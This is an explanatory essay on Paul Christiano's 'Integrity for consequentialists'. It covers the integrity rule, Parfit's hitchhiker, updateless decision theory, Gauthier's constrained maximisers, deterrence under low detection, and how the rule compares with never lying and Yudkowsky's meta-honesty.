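# Paul Christiano's "Integrity for consequentialists"

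## Why a consequentialist is hard to trust, and the rule Christiano proposed

Paul Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* is a short essay in practical ethics. Christiano, a computer scientist best known for his research on AI safety, published it on his blog, The Sideways View, on 14 November 2016. He posted a copy the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He wrote it for people who judge actions by their consequences, and proposed that they make each choice as if it let everyone know that they are the kind of person who makes it.

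Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In the plain version described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is the action with the best overall outcome of all those a person could take at a given moment. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, measures consequences by the welfare of everyone they affect. Act-utilitarianism applies that measure to each act separately, without asking whether the act fits a useful general rule.

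### The trouble with promises

Suppose I promise to help you move house on Saturday, and you turn down two other offers of help because of it. On Saturday morning I find that I could do more good somewhere else. As a consequentialist, I weigh that good against your wasted day, your annoyance and the damage to my reputation. If the good outweighs them, I should break my promise. The fact that you relied on me gives me no further reason to keep it, because consequentialists look to the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, we cannot change the past, so there is no point in fretting over it.

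The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) accepted this conclusion. He granted that breaking a promise weakens people's faith in promising, and that a utilitarian will normally treat this as decisive. But he held that if breaking the promise would still have better total consequences, "then we must break the rule". In *Taking integrity literally*, a reply to Christiano, Benjamin Ross Hoffman observed that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to imply that you should trick people for the greater good.

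You can do this reasoning as well as I can, so you may decline to rely on me. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw the difficulty and concluded that a utilitarian in an ordinary society may have to keep some of his principles to himself. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, explains why this secrecy matters so much. If a utilitarian's neighbours know his principles and roughly how he sees the facts, they can infer when he will exempt himself from the rules everyone else is following. His exemptions are then no longer secret and lose much of their use. Someone who holds these views openly, as Christiano does, and still wants people to trust him cannot use Sidgwick's solution.

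Friendship raises the same worry. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* takes up the objection that your consequentialist friend will leave you "the minute that she can more efficiently promote goodness" without you. Defenders of consequentialism usually answer that friendship is itself very valuable to human beings, and that a standard for which acts are right need not also be a procedure for making decisions. Even if consequences alone make acts right, someone can do better by deciding in some other way. Christiano's proposal concerns the decision procedure, which still weighs consequences but changes which ones are counted.

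In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), the Australian jurist D. H. Hodgson took the problem to its extreme by imagining a society where everyone is a perfectly rational act-utilitarian and everyone knows it. In Piper's reconstruction of the argument, these people reason in a circle. Keeping a promise does more good than breaking it only if the other person expects you to keep it, and she has reason to expect that only if she thinks keeping it would do more good. Each knows that the other is reasoning like this, so neither ever has a reason to expect the promise to be kept. A promise changes nothing in such a society, and neither does a statement of fact. The philosopher David Lewis replied in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972) with an example of two act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, where all goes well only if both press the same colour.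 Lewis argued that Hodgson had tacitly forbidden these people to use any premise beyond those in the description of the case. It is consistent with the case to add that they tell the truth whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs, and then they can coordinate if one tells the other that he will press red. Piper thinks this begs the question, since Hodgson was asking how truthfulness could arise among such people at all. She may be right about how truthfulness arises, but a utilitarian who lives among people with a long history of keeping promises can easily find grounds for Lewis's extra premise.

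Peter Singer gave another reply, which is closer to what Christiano later did. He argued that promise-keeping and truth-telling are valuable practices, and that a utilitarian can keep a promise in order to support the practice. peped's *Summary* (2015), a teaching handout on Singer's paper, raises two objections. First, one broken promise does very little harm to the practice of promising, so a modest benefit from breaking it will outweigh this reason to keep it. Second, Hodgson had already argued that people who train themselves to keep promises that act-utilitarianism would have them break have, to that extent, given up act-utilitarianism. The handout also makes a point that partly weakens Hodgson's charge. If people who apply a theory correctly bring about worse results than they otherwise would, they should not always live by the theory, but it may still be true.

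Bernard Williams's well-known "integrity" objection to utilitarianism uses the word in a different sense from Christiano's (Smart and Williams 1973, *Utilitarianism: For and Against*). He argued that a person who must always be ready to drop his own projects for the general good becomes alienated from them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

If the promise-breaker's reasoning is wrong, it is because of the order of events. You decide whether to rely on me before I decide whether to keep my promise. Decision theorists isolate this feature in a story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

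You are lost in a desert with no money on you. A driver stops and offers to take you to town, where you have cash, but only if she expects you to pay her 100 when you arrive. You cannot sign anything, and nobody will make you pay, but she is a fairly good judge of character. The rescue is worth 1,000,000 to you. Once you are safely in town, should you pay her the 100?

Causal decision theory is the view that a choice should be judged only by what it causes. Paying now cannot cause the rescue, which is already over. Setting aside gratitude and any prospect of meeting the driver again, paying only causes you to lose 100. So if you follow causal decision theory, you keep the money, and a driver who can see that you follow it leaves you in the desert.

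Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. A policy is what you would do in each situation that might arise. You therefore compare being a payer with being a refuser as you would have before you knew whether the driver would take you. Suppose the driver predicts you correctly with probability q, whether you are a payer or a refuser.

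| Policy | She predicts correctly (probability q) | She predicts wrongly (probability 1 − q) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | Rescue, less the payment: 999,900 | Left in the desert: 0 | 999,900 × q |
| Refuse in town | Left in the desert: 0 | Rescue, no payment: 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × (1 − q) |

Paying has the higher expected value when 999,900 × q is larger than 1,000,000 × (1 − q), which happens when q exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,999,900, or about 0.500025. The driver therefore needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. If she is right nine times in ten, someone who pays can expect 899,910, while someone who refuses can expect 100,000.

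The threshold is so low because the payment is tiny compared with the value of the rescue. If the rescue is worth V and the payment is c, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy q exceeds V / (2V − c). For a rescue worth 1,000,000, a payment of 500,000 would require the driver to be right more than two times in three. If the payment were 1,000,000, it would cancel the whole gain from being rescued, so paying would not be the better policy however accurate the driver was.

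An unselfish hitchhiker can have the same problem. Suppose he would give the 100 to a charity that does more good with it than the driver would. Once he is in town, he has an excellent consequentialist reason not to pay, the same kind of reason I had for abandoning you on moving day. A driver who expects him to reason this way will leave him in the desert, just as if he were a cheat.

Before meeting the driver, a follower of causal decision theory would gladly take a pill that made him someone who pays, because taking it would cause his rescue. He can therefore approve of becoming a payer while denying that paying is sensible for someone who has reached town without taking the pill. Christiano leaves room for this position when he writes that he makes decisions using UDT and thinks it is the right way to make them, or "at least the way that you should decide to make decisions".

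A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum copy objected that integrity is irrelevant to an ideal utilitarian, who already takes into account how breaking his word will affect other people's view of him and simply does whatever is best on balance. Christiano replied that this outlook defeats itself in one sense, because an ideal utilitarian should avoid converting others to it and should try to stop being one as soon as possible. He cited Parfit's hitchhiker as the standard example. The commenter was not persuaded. He replied that if aliens would torture the world should anybody believe in utilitarianism, any utilitarian must already accept that it would be best for nobody to believe it, and that this does not make the theory false. That seems correct, and the same concession makes Hodgson's argument less damaging. But the hitchhiker needs a way to decide that will get him a lift, and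 utilitarianism could be true without giving him one.

### The integrity rule

Christiano starts with ordinary consequentialist reasoning, in which he considers the consequences of each possible action and picks the action whose consequences he likes best. To act with integrity, when he imagines taking an option, he also pretends that his choice "causes everyone to know that I am the kind of person" who would make it. He counts the good or bad effects of that knowledge among the option's consequences.

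The pretence also covers what people believed before the choice. When Christiano considers breaking a promise to you, he counts the harm that would have been done if you had known all along that he would break it under these conditions. That harm is usually present and often very large, because he usually made the promise so that you would believe he would keep it, and your knowing otherwise would have defeated that purpose. Smart's utilitarian instead counts the faith people will lose in promises from now on, which may be close to nothing if the breach stays hidden. Under the integrity rule, a hidden breach counts as heavily as an open one, because Christiano reasons as if you had known about it.

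The words "under these conditions" matter because the rule's effect depends on why I break the promise. Suppose I break a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital. If you had known that I skip lunch in emergencies, you would probably have made the date anyway, so the rule adds almost no reason to keep it. But if I break it because someone more amusing has turned up, you might well have made other plans if you had known I would do that.

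Keeping a secret is another example, here with made-up numbers. A friend has told you something in confidence, and passing it on would do 10 units of good. Had she never told you, you would have been 40 units worse off, perhaps because you could not have helped her with the problem or because you would have been less close. If you count only future effects and assume she never finds out, talking gives a gain of 10, so you talk. Under the integrity rule, you also count what would have happened if she had known you would talk. She would not have told you, which is a loss of 40. The total is 10 − 40 = −30, so you keep quiet. Christiano thinks that in many cases a friend who knew he would talk would not have confided in him, and that this loss is usually larger than anything he could gain by talking.

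Christiano calls this "a weird kind of effect", since it runs backwards in time and may contradict what he has already seen. The friend did tell him, yet he has to imagine that his present choice caused her not to. To do this, he pictures the alternative in which she said nothing, considers how bad that would have been, and decides as if he did not yet know whether she would tell him. He does not believe he can change the past, but he declines to take advantage of knowing that she told him.

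As in the hitchhiker's problem, where the driver decides whether to give a lift by predicting whether you will pay, your friend decides whether to tell you a secret by predicting whether you will keep it. Pretending that she knew what you would do means setting q at 1, as though she could not misjudge you. Real friends often misjudge people, but Christiano still thinks the pretence leads to roughly the right decisions, because people form opinions of one another in many ordinary ways.

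Christiano describes his simple statement of the rule as an approximation, and the example of the secret shows one way it is inexact. If you decide as though you did not know whether your friend would confide in you, then in the case where she stays silent you lose the 10 as well as the 40, since you cannot pass on what you never heard. Being someone who keeps secrets is worth 40 to you and being someone who talks is worth nothing, a difference of 40 where the simple tally gave 30. Both methods have you keep quiet here, but they can disagree when it is uncertain whether your friend would have stayed silent. Let p be the chance that she would have, had she known you would talk. By the simple tally, you talk when 10 exceeds 40 × p, so p has to be below 0.25. Comparing policies, you talk when 50 × (1 − p) exceeds 40, so p has to be below 0.2. The difference is small here but grows with the gain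 from talking. If she would certainly have stayed silent, the simple tally has you talk for a gain of 60, since that exceeds the 40. Comparing policies, no gain is large enough, because she would never tell you the secret if she knew you would talk.

### Why not just keep every promise?

Most consequentialists who worry about trust turn to something plainer, a firm rule such as "never break a promise", which they do not weigh against other harms and benefits. Christiano notes that many consequentialists claim to live by rules like "my word is inviolable" and defend them by pointing to the good results of having them. The standard philosophical objection is Smart's charge of "rule worship". Smart asks why someone who adopted a rule for the sake of human happiness should stick to it when they know that doing so this time will do less good.

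Christiano has two practical objections to firm rules about keeping one's word. The first is that they are too demanding. The people he knows who take promises most seriously "basically never make them". If a promise binds you whatever happens afterwards, making one is risky, so a careful person stops making them and nobody benefits from her reliability. The second is that they cover too little. Christiano estimates that someone who keeps only the literal content of his word is "only a marginally more useful ally" than someone with no scruples. Most of what we count on from each other is never put into words. Colleagues don't promise not to read a letter you left on the desk, and one who promised not to show your draft to a rival could describe it to the rival without breaking his word.

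The integrity rule covers both the letter and the dinner, because in each case you can ask how the other person would have behaved if she had known. It also makes promises easier to give, since some of them lapse when circumstances change enough. The drawback is that Christiano still weighs his word against other considerations, though he gives it a lot of weight, whereas a firm rule would rule out the weighing. He concedes that he will sometimes break his word and sometimes lie. He also does not discuss an advantage of keeping promises to the letter, which is that outsiders can check whether I turned up on Saturday more easily than whether I weighed my absence honestly.

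Christiano offers little evidence against firm rules, only a remark about people he knows and a report on his own experience. He says his definition has worked "much better than the deontological constraints it replaced", meaning the duties he used to follow regardless of consequences, but he gives no cases to compare. His argument that unspoken expectations matter more than the wording of promises doesn't depend on his experience, and it is the stronger of his two complaints. He also warns that someone who commits fully to consequentialism without a precise idea of integrity may arrive at a version of integrity that is "either short-sighted or terminally timid".

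### The version of 2013

Christiano posted an earlier attempt at the idea on another blog, Rational Altruist, on 23 August 2013. *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013) describes a theory called T-consequentialism, which is defined partly in terms of itself. It recommends whichever available action would be best for it to recommend, judged by what would happen if it did.

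T-consequentialism again recommends keeping a friend's secret. If it recommended betrayal, she would not have trusted you with the secret, and that is worse than having her trust and keeping quiet. The definition looks circular but is harmless, because you can work out what would follow from each possible recommendation before picking one. Hodgson had charged act-utilitarianism with defeating itself. Christiano argued briefly that T-consequentialism escapes this charge because, by definition, any other recommendation would have had worse consequences.

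The argument is sound if we assume that your friend's trust depends on what a theory recommends. That is plausible if she knows you follow T-consequentialism and can work out what it implies, but few friends know that much. In the 2016 essay, her trust depends instead on her sense of what you are like, so she needs no opinion about consequentialism. This makes the rule far easier to use, but its soundness now depends on how well the people around us can tell what kind of person they are dealing with.

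## Does the pretence lead to the right decisions?

Christiano pretends that his choices can change what people already expected of him. *Integrity for consequentialists* argues that this pretence leads him to about the same decisions as counting how his choices really bear on other people's beliefs. People form their expectations of him from several sources, and each source gives him a reason to act with integrity. Together the sources account for everything people expect of him, so he can replace them all with the one imaginary influence without changing his decisions much.

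### Where people's expectations come from

Christiano mentions that some of his reasons matter only because he uses UDT, but he doesn't say which. The table sorts them, using the example of the friend who told you a secret.

| What your friend goes on | The reason it gives you to keep quiet | Does causal decision theory accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past dealings with you | Talking will change what she expects of you | Yes, but only for what she expects from now on |
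| Past dealings with people like you | Talking will make her trust them less, and you wish them well | Yes |
| Past dealings with people like you | If you talk, people who reason like you probably talk too, and you want them to treat you well | No, it needs correlated decisions |
| Your reputation | Talking will damage it | Yes, from now on |
| Reasoning about what you would do | She was roughly simulating the decision you are now making | No, it needs UDT |
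| Reading your manner and character | People who would talk tend to come across that way | Only as a reason to have become discreet earlier |

The causal reasons concern the trust your friend will have later, whereas the pretence concerns the trust that led her to confide in you. The two can still give the same total. Suppose she judges you by your last ten chances to reveal a secret, so that one lapse makes her a tenth less likely to confide in you on each of the next ten occasions. If each confidence is worth 40 to you, you lose 4 each time and 40 altogether, the same loss you count under the pretence. But if you are about to move abroad and she will have only two more secrets to tell you, you lose 8 by revealing this one and gain 10. A follower of causal decision theory will therefore behave much as Christiano does for most of a long friendship, but worse as it nears its end.

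UDT fills some of that gap, because your friend had already judged your character before she spoke. How much it fills depends on how well she judges, since Christiano's claim about reading character holds only to the extent that her reading is unbiased. If she trusts everyone with a kind face, your decision has little to do with her trust. In a comment six years after the essay, Christiano said he had become more sympathetic to "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that your choice is evidence of what similar reasoners do elsewhere, even where you can never affect them. He thought this idea slightly strengthened the case for his rule.

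### From all the influence to the same decision

The sources add up to 100% because they are defined as everything that shaped your friend's belief. That doesn't mean your choice influenced all of them. If she trusts you partly because you remind her of her brother, that part of her trust would be there whether or not you were going to talk.

Let s be the share of her belief that responds to your choice. Suppose half her trust rests on your own record, which is 80% responsive to the choice you are making now, and half on what people like you usually do, which is 20% responsive. Then s is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. As before, you would gain 10 by talking, and you would lose 40 if she had never told you. The real loss from talking is therefore 40s, or 20, so you keep quiet. In general, you should keep quiet when 40s is more than 10, or s is above 0.25.

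The pretence sets s at 1. It gives the wrong answer only when the gain from talking, divided by the loss, lies between the true s and 1. Here that ratio is 0.25, so the pretence gives the right answer with any friend who can read you moderately well. If the gain were 30, the ratio would be 0.75. With s at 0.5 you should then talk, since 30 is more than 20, but under the pretence you keep quiet. Christiano's claim of "basically the same decision" therefore holds when betrayal gains little compared with what trust is worth, which he thinks is usual with secrets, but not in close calls, where the pretence makes you too scrupulous.

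*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) reaches the same inequality from a game in which each of two players can pay c to give the other a larger benefit b. One player intends to pay and thinks the other will pay with probability β. He also thinks that if he changes his mind, she will sense it with probability α and keep her money too. Paying is then worth βb − c to him, and changing his mind is worth (1 − α)βb, so he should pay when αβb is greater than c. If b is 40, c is 10 and she is certain to pay unless she senses that he has changed his mind, α has to be above 0.25.

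Capraro and Halpern suggest that people cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments because they are used to being partly readable in daily life and still believe they are in the laboratory, where nobody can read them. They cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. This is awkward for Christiano, because if you rely on your own sense of how readable you are, you will probably set s too high, and the pretence raises it further.

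### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier had made a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that even a self-interested person has reason to keep agreements. He described a "straightforward maximiser", who keeps an agreement only if doing so is in her interest when the time comes. A "constrained maximiser" does her part in a joint plan even when cheating would benefit her more, provided she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Mintoff points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) that a constrained maximiser must first estimate how likely the others are to do their part, so she doesn't cooperate with people she expects to cheat her.

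The obvious reply is that it would be better still to look constrained and cheat. Gauthier answered that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell, imperfectly, what they are like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. If so, the pretence suits a government or a large charity better than it suits an individual.

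Gauthier at first argued that a constrained maximiser does better because she has some chance of cooperating and a straightforward maximiser has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects him, because her chance must be high enough to make up for the times when someone exploits her. If being exploited is worth nothing, her chance of spotting a cheat, multiplied by the value of cooperation, must exceed what she would get without cooperating. With cooperation worth 40 and going without it worth 10, she must spot cheats more than a quarter of the time. Each player must also know how good the others are at spotting cheats, and know that the others know it, which is a demanding condition for a group of friends to meet.

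Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that the argument arguably works only for one person entering a population that follows simple rules and doesn't calculate. This is a problem for Gauthier, who wanted to justify morality to a whole society of people who calculate. It is less of a problem for Christiano, who asks how one person should behave among neighbours who mostly trust by habit.

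Derek Parfit thought Gauthier had shown only that being trustworthy is to your advantage, which does not make each trustworthy act rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines you on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless you obey him. Each of you can see what the other is like. To avoid becoming his slave, you make yourself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Parfit thinks you were right to change yourself, but that it would be irrational to die for the coconut. In the same way, trustworthiness helps you while you negotiate an agreement, but there are promises you could later break "secretly and swiftly" to your advantage. Anyone who agrees with Parfit is like the hitchhiker who would gladly take the pill but sees no sense in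 paying. Christiano's essay can advise such a reader only on what sort of person to become.

Christiano's rule seems to me to have an advantage over Gauthier's argument, because the pretence gives a practised liar and someone who blushes when lying the same answer about whether to keep a secret. If you put the true value of s into the calculation, the liar has less reason to keep the secret.

### Guessing a number and bombing Moscow

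Christiano gives two cases in which he would not rely on the pretence. In the first, you and he try to think of the same number from 1 to 20. Suppose he picks 17. Nothing in his character points you to that number, and if you choose at random, the chance of a match is 1 in 20. But if he took the pretence literally, he would suppose that picking 17 makes you know he is a person who picks 17, so a match is certain. If he pays 5 to play and wins 20 for a match, he would then expect to gain 15, when he should expect to lose 4.

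The second case is a threat. If you invade Latvia, Christiano says, the theory that being "arbitrarily vindictive" guarantees you would never have invaded won't lead him to bomb Moscow. Suppose he loses 100 if you invade and another 1,000 if he bombs, and you would certainly invade if he were not going to bomb. Let d be the chance that a policy of bombing deters you. With that policy he expects to lose 1,100 × (1 − d), and without it he loses 100. Bombing is the better policy only if d is above 10/11, or about 91%. Under the pretence, d is 1. Because the threat risks 1,000 to protect 100, even a small chance that you misread him makes it a bad policy. Keeping a secret sacrifices 10 to protect 40, so it can remain a good policy even when misreading is much more likely.

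For such cases Christiano refers the reader back to UDT and "a reasonable account of logical uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about things you could in principle work out from what you already know. He admits that the answer sometimes depends on open philosophical questions, but he thinks really hard cases are rare. To apply his rule, you therefore need some sense of whether the other person could have known what you would do, which the rule itself doesn't provide.

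### When nobody will find out

If nobody will ever learn what you did, and the people affected know nothing about you and have never met anyone like you, then s is zero and the pretence doesn't stand in for any real influence. Christiano asks whether he should then go back to being "a consequentialist jerk". He treats this case as one end of a range and argues that it shows little about the rest.

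The essay has three graphs, with the cost of behaving badly on the vertical axis. The first has only two points, the case where nobody will know and the ordinary case where people will. The second joins them with a straight line, so the cost always falls as the chance of discovery falls. Christiano thinks the truth is closer to the third, a curve that changes quickly near the undetectable case and much less elsewhere. One commenter thought his arguments implied a line sloping the other way. Christiano replied that the axis shows the net cost of being a jerk, which is higher when people are more likely to notice. The cost of being perceived as one falls as detection becomes more likely.

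He argues for the curve with an example in which Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing if Bob behaves badly. To deter him, she has to respond ten times as severely when the chance is 5%. If Bob gains 10 by cheating, a penalty of 20 at a 50% chance just cancels his gain, because it gives him an expected loss of 10, and so does a penalty of 200 at a 5% chance. But the most Alice can do is end the friendship and warn everyone they know, which the table counts as a penalty of 500.

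| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a gain of 10 | Penalty Alice can impose | Bob's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| 2% | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 500 | 0.5 |

Bob's expected loss stays at 10 until the chance of detection drops below 2%, and then it falls to zero. This is roughly the pattern Christiano describes, but the threshold depends on how much Bob stands to gain. If he stands to gain 100, the same limit of 500 stops deterring him once the chance of detection is below 20%. The argument is therefore weakest for large, well-hidden betrayals, where a consequentialist who thinks he is saving the world is most likely to be tempted. Christiano acknowledges that the effect is smaller if doubling a penalty more than doubles Alice's loss from imposing it.

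His next reason is about evidence rather than punishment. Alice sees less of what people do when they are hard to catch, so she learns more from each thing she does see. She might find out what happened on 100 of 200 occasions when cheating is easy to catch, but on only 10 of 200 when it is hard. Each cheat she discovers would then move her estimate of how often people cheat by 1 percentage point in the easy cases and by 10 in the hard ones. Christiano notes that this requires a reasonable amount of data. If Alice starts with an opinion worth another ten observations, the shifts are 1/110 and 1/20, so a cheat in the hard cases moves her estimate only 5.5 times as much as one in the easy cases.

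Christiano also thinks people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he probably won't get caught, because they take it as better evidence of his real character. That sounds right to me, but he offers no evidence for it. One commenter doubted that people judge this way at all. The commenter said we can't tell what chance a cheat thought he had of being caught, and we often assume rule-breakers are irrational and just expect to get away with it. He proposed a simpler account in which people forgive you once if you apologise and make amends, but stop trusting you if you keep cheating.

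Christiano did not answer this in the thread, and it matters because if Alice's penalty is 20 whatever the odds of detection, Bob's expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection is 1, and the straight line is correct after all. The argument from scarce data holds up better, since Alice only needs to notice that an act was well hidden, which is easier than guessing what Bob thought his chances were.

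Christiano's last point about secrecy is that there are many ways to be found out. An act is undetectable only if nobody can observe it, nobody could tell from your manner beforehand that you would do it, and nobody knows anything about how you make decisions. People who are sure they won't be caught have usually considered only one of these risks. If each of the three independently has a 1% chance of exposing you, the total chance is about 3%, which in the example is enough for Alice to deter Bob.

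### Why not calculate each case?

Christiano accepts that, after all this, the best level of integrity may still be a little below 100%. He chooses 100% anyway, partly because integrity is efficient. Many deals that would benefit both sides depend on one trusting the other, and it is even better if they don't have to spell out their commitments first. If full integrity is best for everyone together and nearly full integrity is best for him, he would rather give up the small personal gain. He cares about the people around him, and he expects to get back some of the value he creates for them.

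The sacrifice is small only if s is high. If L is the harm you would suffer from losing someone's trust, you can lose at most L × (1 − s) by wrongly keeping faith. When L is 40, that is 4 if s is 0.9 and 28 if s is 0.3. This argument is also an odd one to offer a strict utilitarian, who has already counted the benefits to everyone else and has no separate personal optimum to give up. It makes more sense for someone with some goals of his own, as most people have.

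Christiano's other reason is that behaving with integrity is much simpler than working out exactly when you can skimp, and it works best when it is unconditional. It also suits emotions people already have, such as the wish to behave honourably. I find this the most persuasive part of the case for setting s at 1. Nobody knows the true value of s for a particular friend at a particular time, and people usually try to estimate it only after they have thought of a reason to talk.

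Two commenters thought none of this supports Christiano's rule. One said the rule "looks entirely disjoint" from the arguments for it, which are ordinary consequentialist reasons for honesty. Christiano agreed that no universal rule exists, but said he had tried to show that the right behaviour depends less on context than one might expect, so a simple approximation can be robust. I think the commenter is partly right. The arguments support giving a lot of weight to what others would have expected of you, and a rule that set s at 0.8 would fit them just as well. But they are still relevant to the rule, because the pretence leads to fewer mistakes when s is higher.

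The other commenter had argued that an ideal utilitarian needs no concept of integrity, and Christiano had replied with Parfit's hitchhiker. The commenter also said that consequentialists should look at what actually happens when they act, not at how imaginary, idealised people would respond. An agent who could work out every effect of every policy would indeed not need the pretence, but Christiano offers it to people who can't.

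This commenter also accused Christiano of merely asserting that his version of integrity is best. He said that in practice others trust us as far as we respect the usual social standards. For example, we tell friends we will be there for them no matter what, and he thought someone who listed the exceptions would seem strange and lose their trust. Christiano answered that the promise is straightforward if you mean what people will understand by it. He defended his arguments while conceding that "they aren't totally tight". Another reader suggested that Christiano's rule already covers the usual standards, since anyone who wants people to have thought him decent will follow them unless he says beforehand that he won't.

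### Can someone exploit you for it?

If others can predict how you decide, perhaps they can exploit you. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in November 2024, gives an example involving logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes UDT. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose one player follows LDT and the other is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's number can't change, so the LDT player's best choice is $1, and the rock gets $9. A second LDT player in the rock's place would average at most $5.

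You can't profit from this by turning yourself into a rock, because the LDT player would see that you had done it on purpose and refuse to give in. The post generalises the result to argue that no way of deciding is best in every situation. If you always give in to the rock, the rock does better against you than a copy of you would. If you sometimes refuse, you do worse against the rock than someone who always takes the dollar.

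Commenters objected that the game is unfair in a technical sense, since the payoff depends on how you reach your decision as well as on what you do. Some also pointed to the known defence of sometimes refusing unequal demands. If you accept a demand for $9 with a probability of 0.55, whoever makes it gets $4.95 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. But against a real rock, you then average only 55 cents.

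The post recommends Christiano's essay for the practical benefits of this style of decision-making. Because the proof applies to every way of deciding, it is no special reason to reject his, but it does suggest where his rule could leave you worse off. Suppose a colleague demands nine-tenths of the credit for joint work. Under the pretence, you ask what she would have demanded if she had known you would give in, and that gives you a reason to refuse. This reasoning is sound if she chose her demand with you in mind. If she makes the same demand of everyone and never lowers it, refusing only loses you the remaining tenth.

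## What the rule says about lying, gossip and retaliation

Someone who follows Christiano's rule will sometimes lie. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, he writes that he "will probably lie" if you ask him something he doesn't want to answer and declining to answer would itself give away what he wants to hide.

### A question you can't refuse

Suppose your colleague Ann has told you in confidence that she is looking for another job, and her manager asks you whether she is thinking of leaving. He knows you would happily say no if she weren't, so he will guess the truth if you decline to answer.

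To apply the rule, you imagine that lying makes the manager know you would say no whatever the truth was. He then learns nothing from your answer, so if he thought before lunch that there was a 20% chance of Ann leaving, he still thinks so afterwards. An ordinary liar hopes to lower the manager's estimate to zero, but you can't count that as a benefit here. You can still count the benefit of not giving Ann away.

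The drawback is that the manager can't rely on your "no" when it is true. If exposing Ann would do 40 units of harm and having him believe you on this subject is worth 5, you would lie. If you were only hiding her low opinion of the canteen, exposure might do 2 units of harm, and you would decline to answer and let him guess.

One commenter proposed declining some harmless questions too, so that people can't tell which refusals hide something. The commenter thought the trust this preserved would far outweigh the drawbacks. How well it works depends on how often you do it. Suppose managers ask you this sort of question 100 times, and on 20 occasions there is a secret. If you decline on those 20 and on 20 of the harmless ones, a refusal means a 50% chance of a secret. To keep that chance at 20%, you have to decline all 100 times. The managers then learn no more than they would from someone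 who always answers "no", and you have told no lies. So if you can refuse every time, Christiano's rule gives you no reason to prefer the lie, unless refusing is rude or has some other drawback.

Often you can't avoid lying by refusing to answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, explains why in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). If he wants to be able to refuse to say what he was doing on a night when he hid a fugitive, he also has to refuse about every other night, since he might have been hiding one then too. He would soon be unable to answer anything, and the police, who have never heard of his policy, would not be persuaded by it. He thinks consistent refusal works for special subjects where people expect it, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons.

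### Three standards of honesty

The simplest standard is never to say anything false. Yudkowsky calls it the wizard's code, after an Ursula Le Guin novel in which wizards may withhold the truth but never speak falsely. He has tried to live by it, and thinks it makes him easier to believe and forces him to notice when his own thoughts are not quite true. But he has never recommended it to anyone else, because it takes quick thinking in conversation to avoid even routine falsehoods, such as answering "How are you?" with "Fine" on a bad day.

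It is also less firm than it sounds. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a December 2019 reply to Yudkowsky, points out that words can mean many things depending on context. If Ann emailed you her plans to leave, you could tell her manager that she "hasn't said a word" about it, which is arguably true but would deceive him.

Yudkowsky's alternative, meta-honesty, is to lie only where an unusually honest person would, and to be absolutely honest if someone asks what you would lie about. If he tells you that he spent last night at home, and you know his exceptions, you can rule out a trip to the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. You can also rule out a secret date, because he would have said that he couldn't tell you where he was. But you can't tell whether he was hiding a fugitive, because he would lie about that.

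The result is the same as in Ann's case. Christiano acts as if the other person knows when he lies, while Yudkowsky wants the other person to be able to find out by asking. Christiano was being meta-honest when he published the circumstances in which he would probably lie, although the term did not exist yet.

| Situation | Never lie | Meta-honesty | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's manager asks if she is leaving | Dodge or decline, even if he then guesses | Lie only if you would publicly defend it as what an unusually honest person should do | Lie if exposing her costs more than the trust you would lose |
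| Soldiers ask if you are hiding refugees | Say nothing false | Lie | Lie, if the harm it prevents outweighs the trust it costs |
| A friend asks when you would lie to her | Tell her "never" | Tell her the truth, leaving out details that would expose a secret | Weigh a lie like any other, at a usually very high cost |

Yudkowsky warns that meta-honesty does not permit people to lie just because they admit when they would. He still counts such lies as deception, because nobody keeps all of another person's exceptions in mind, so he asks himself whether he would defend a lie to someone who had never heard of his code. For example, he says that if he had robbed a bank during a temporary schizophrenic breakdown, he might conceal it from the public, but he would tell people whose dealings with him depended on his stability, and he would give up some positions of trust. Pace (2019), in *[Review]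 Meta-Honesty*, says he might tell outright falsehoods to help free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned. He thinks people need to compare such cases because they disagree about when lying is acceptable.

Publishing your exceptions has a drawback. According to *How Not to Lie* (2001), a lie to protect people in your house works only if you aren't known as someone who would tell it. A reputation as a hopeless liar would help, but you can't get one by announcing it. You would have to become a hopeless liar, and then you couldn't fool the secret police. Under the pretence, the soldiers already know you would lie, so they search the house whatever you tell them. In reality, soldiers who have never met you know very little about you, so the pretence is misleading here too.

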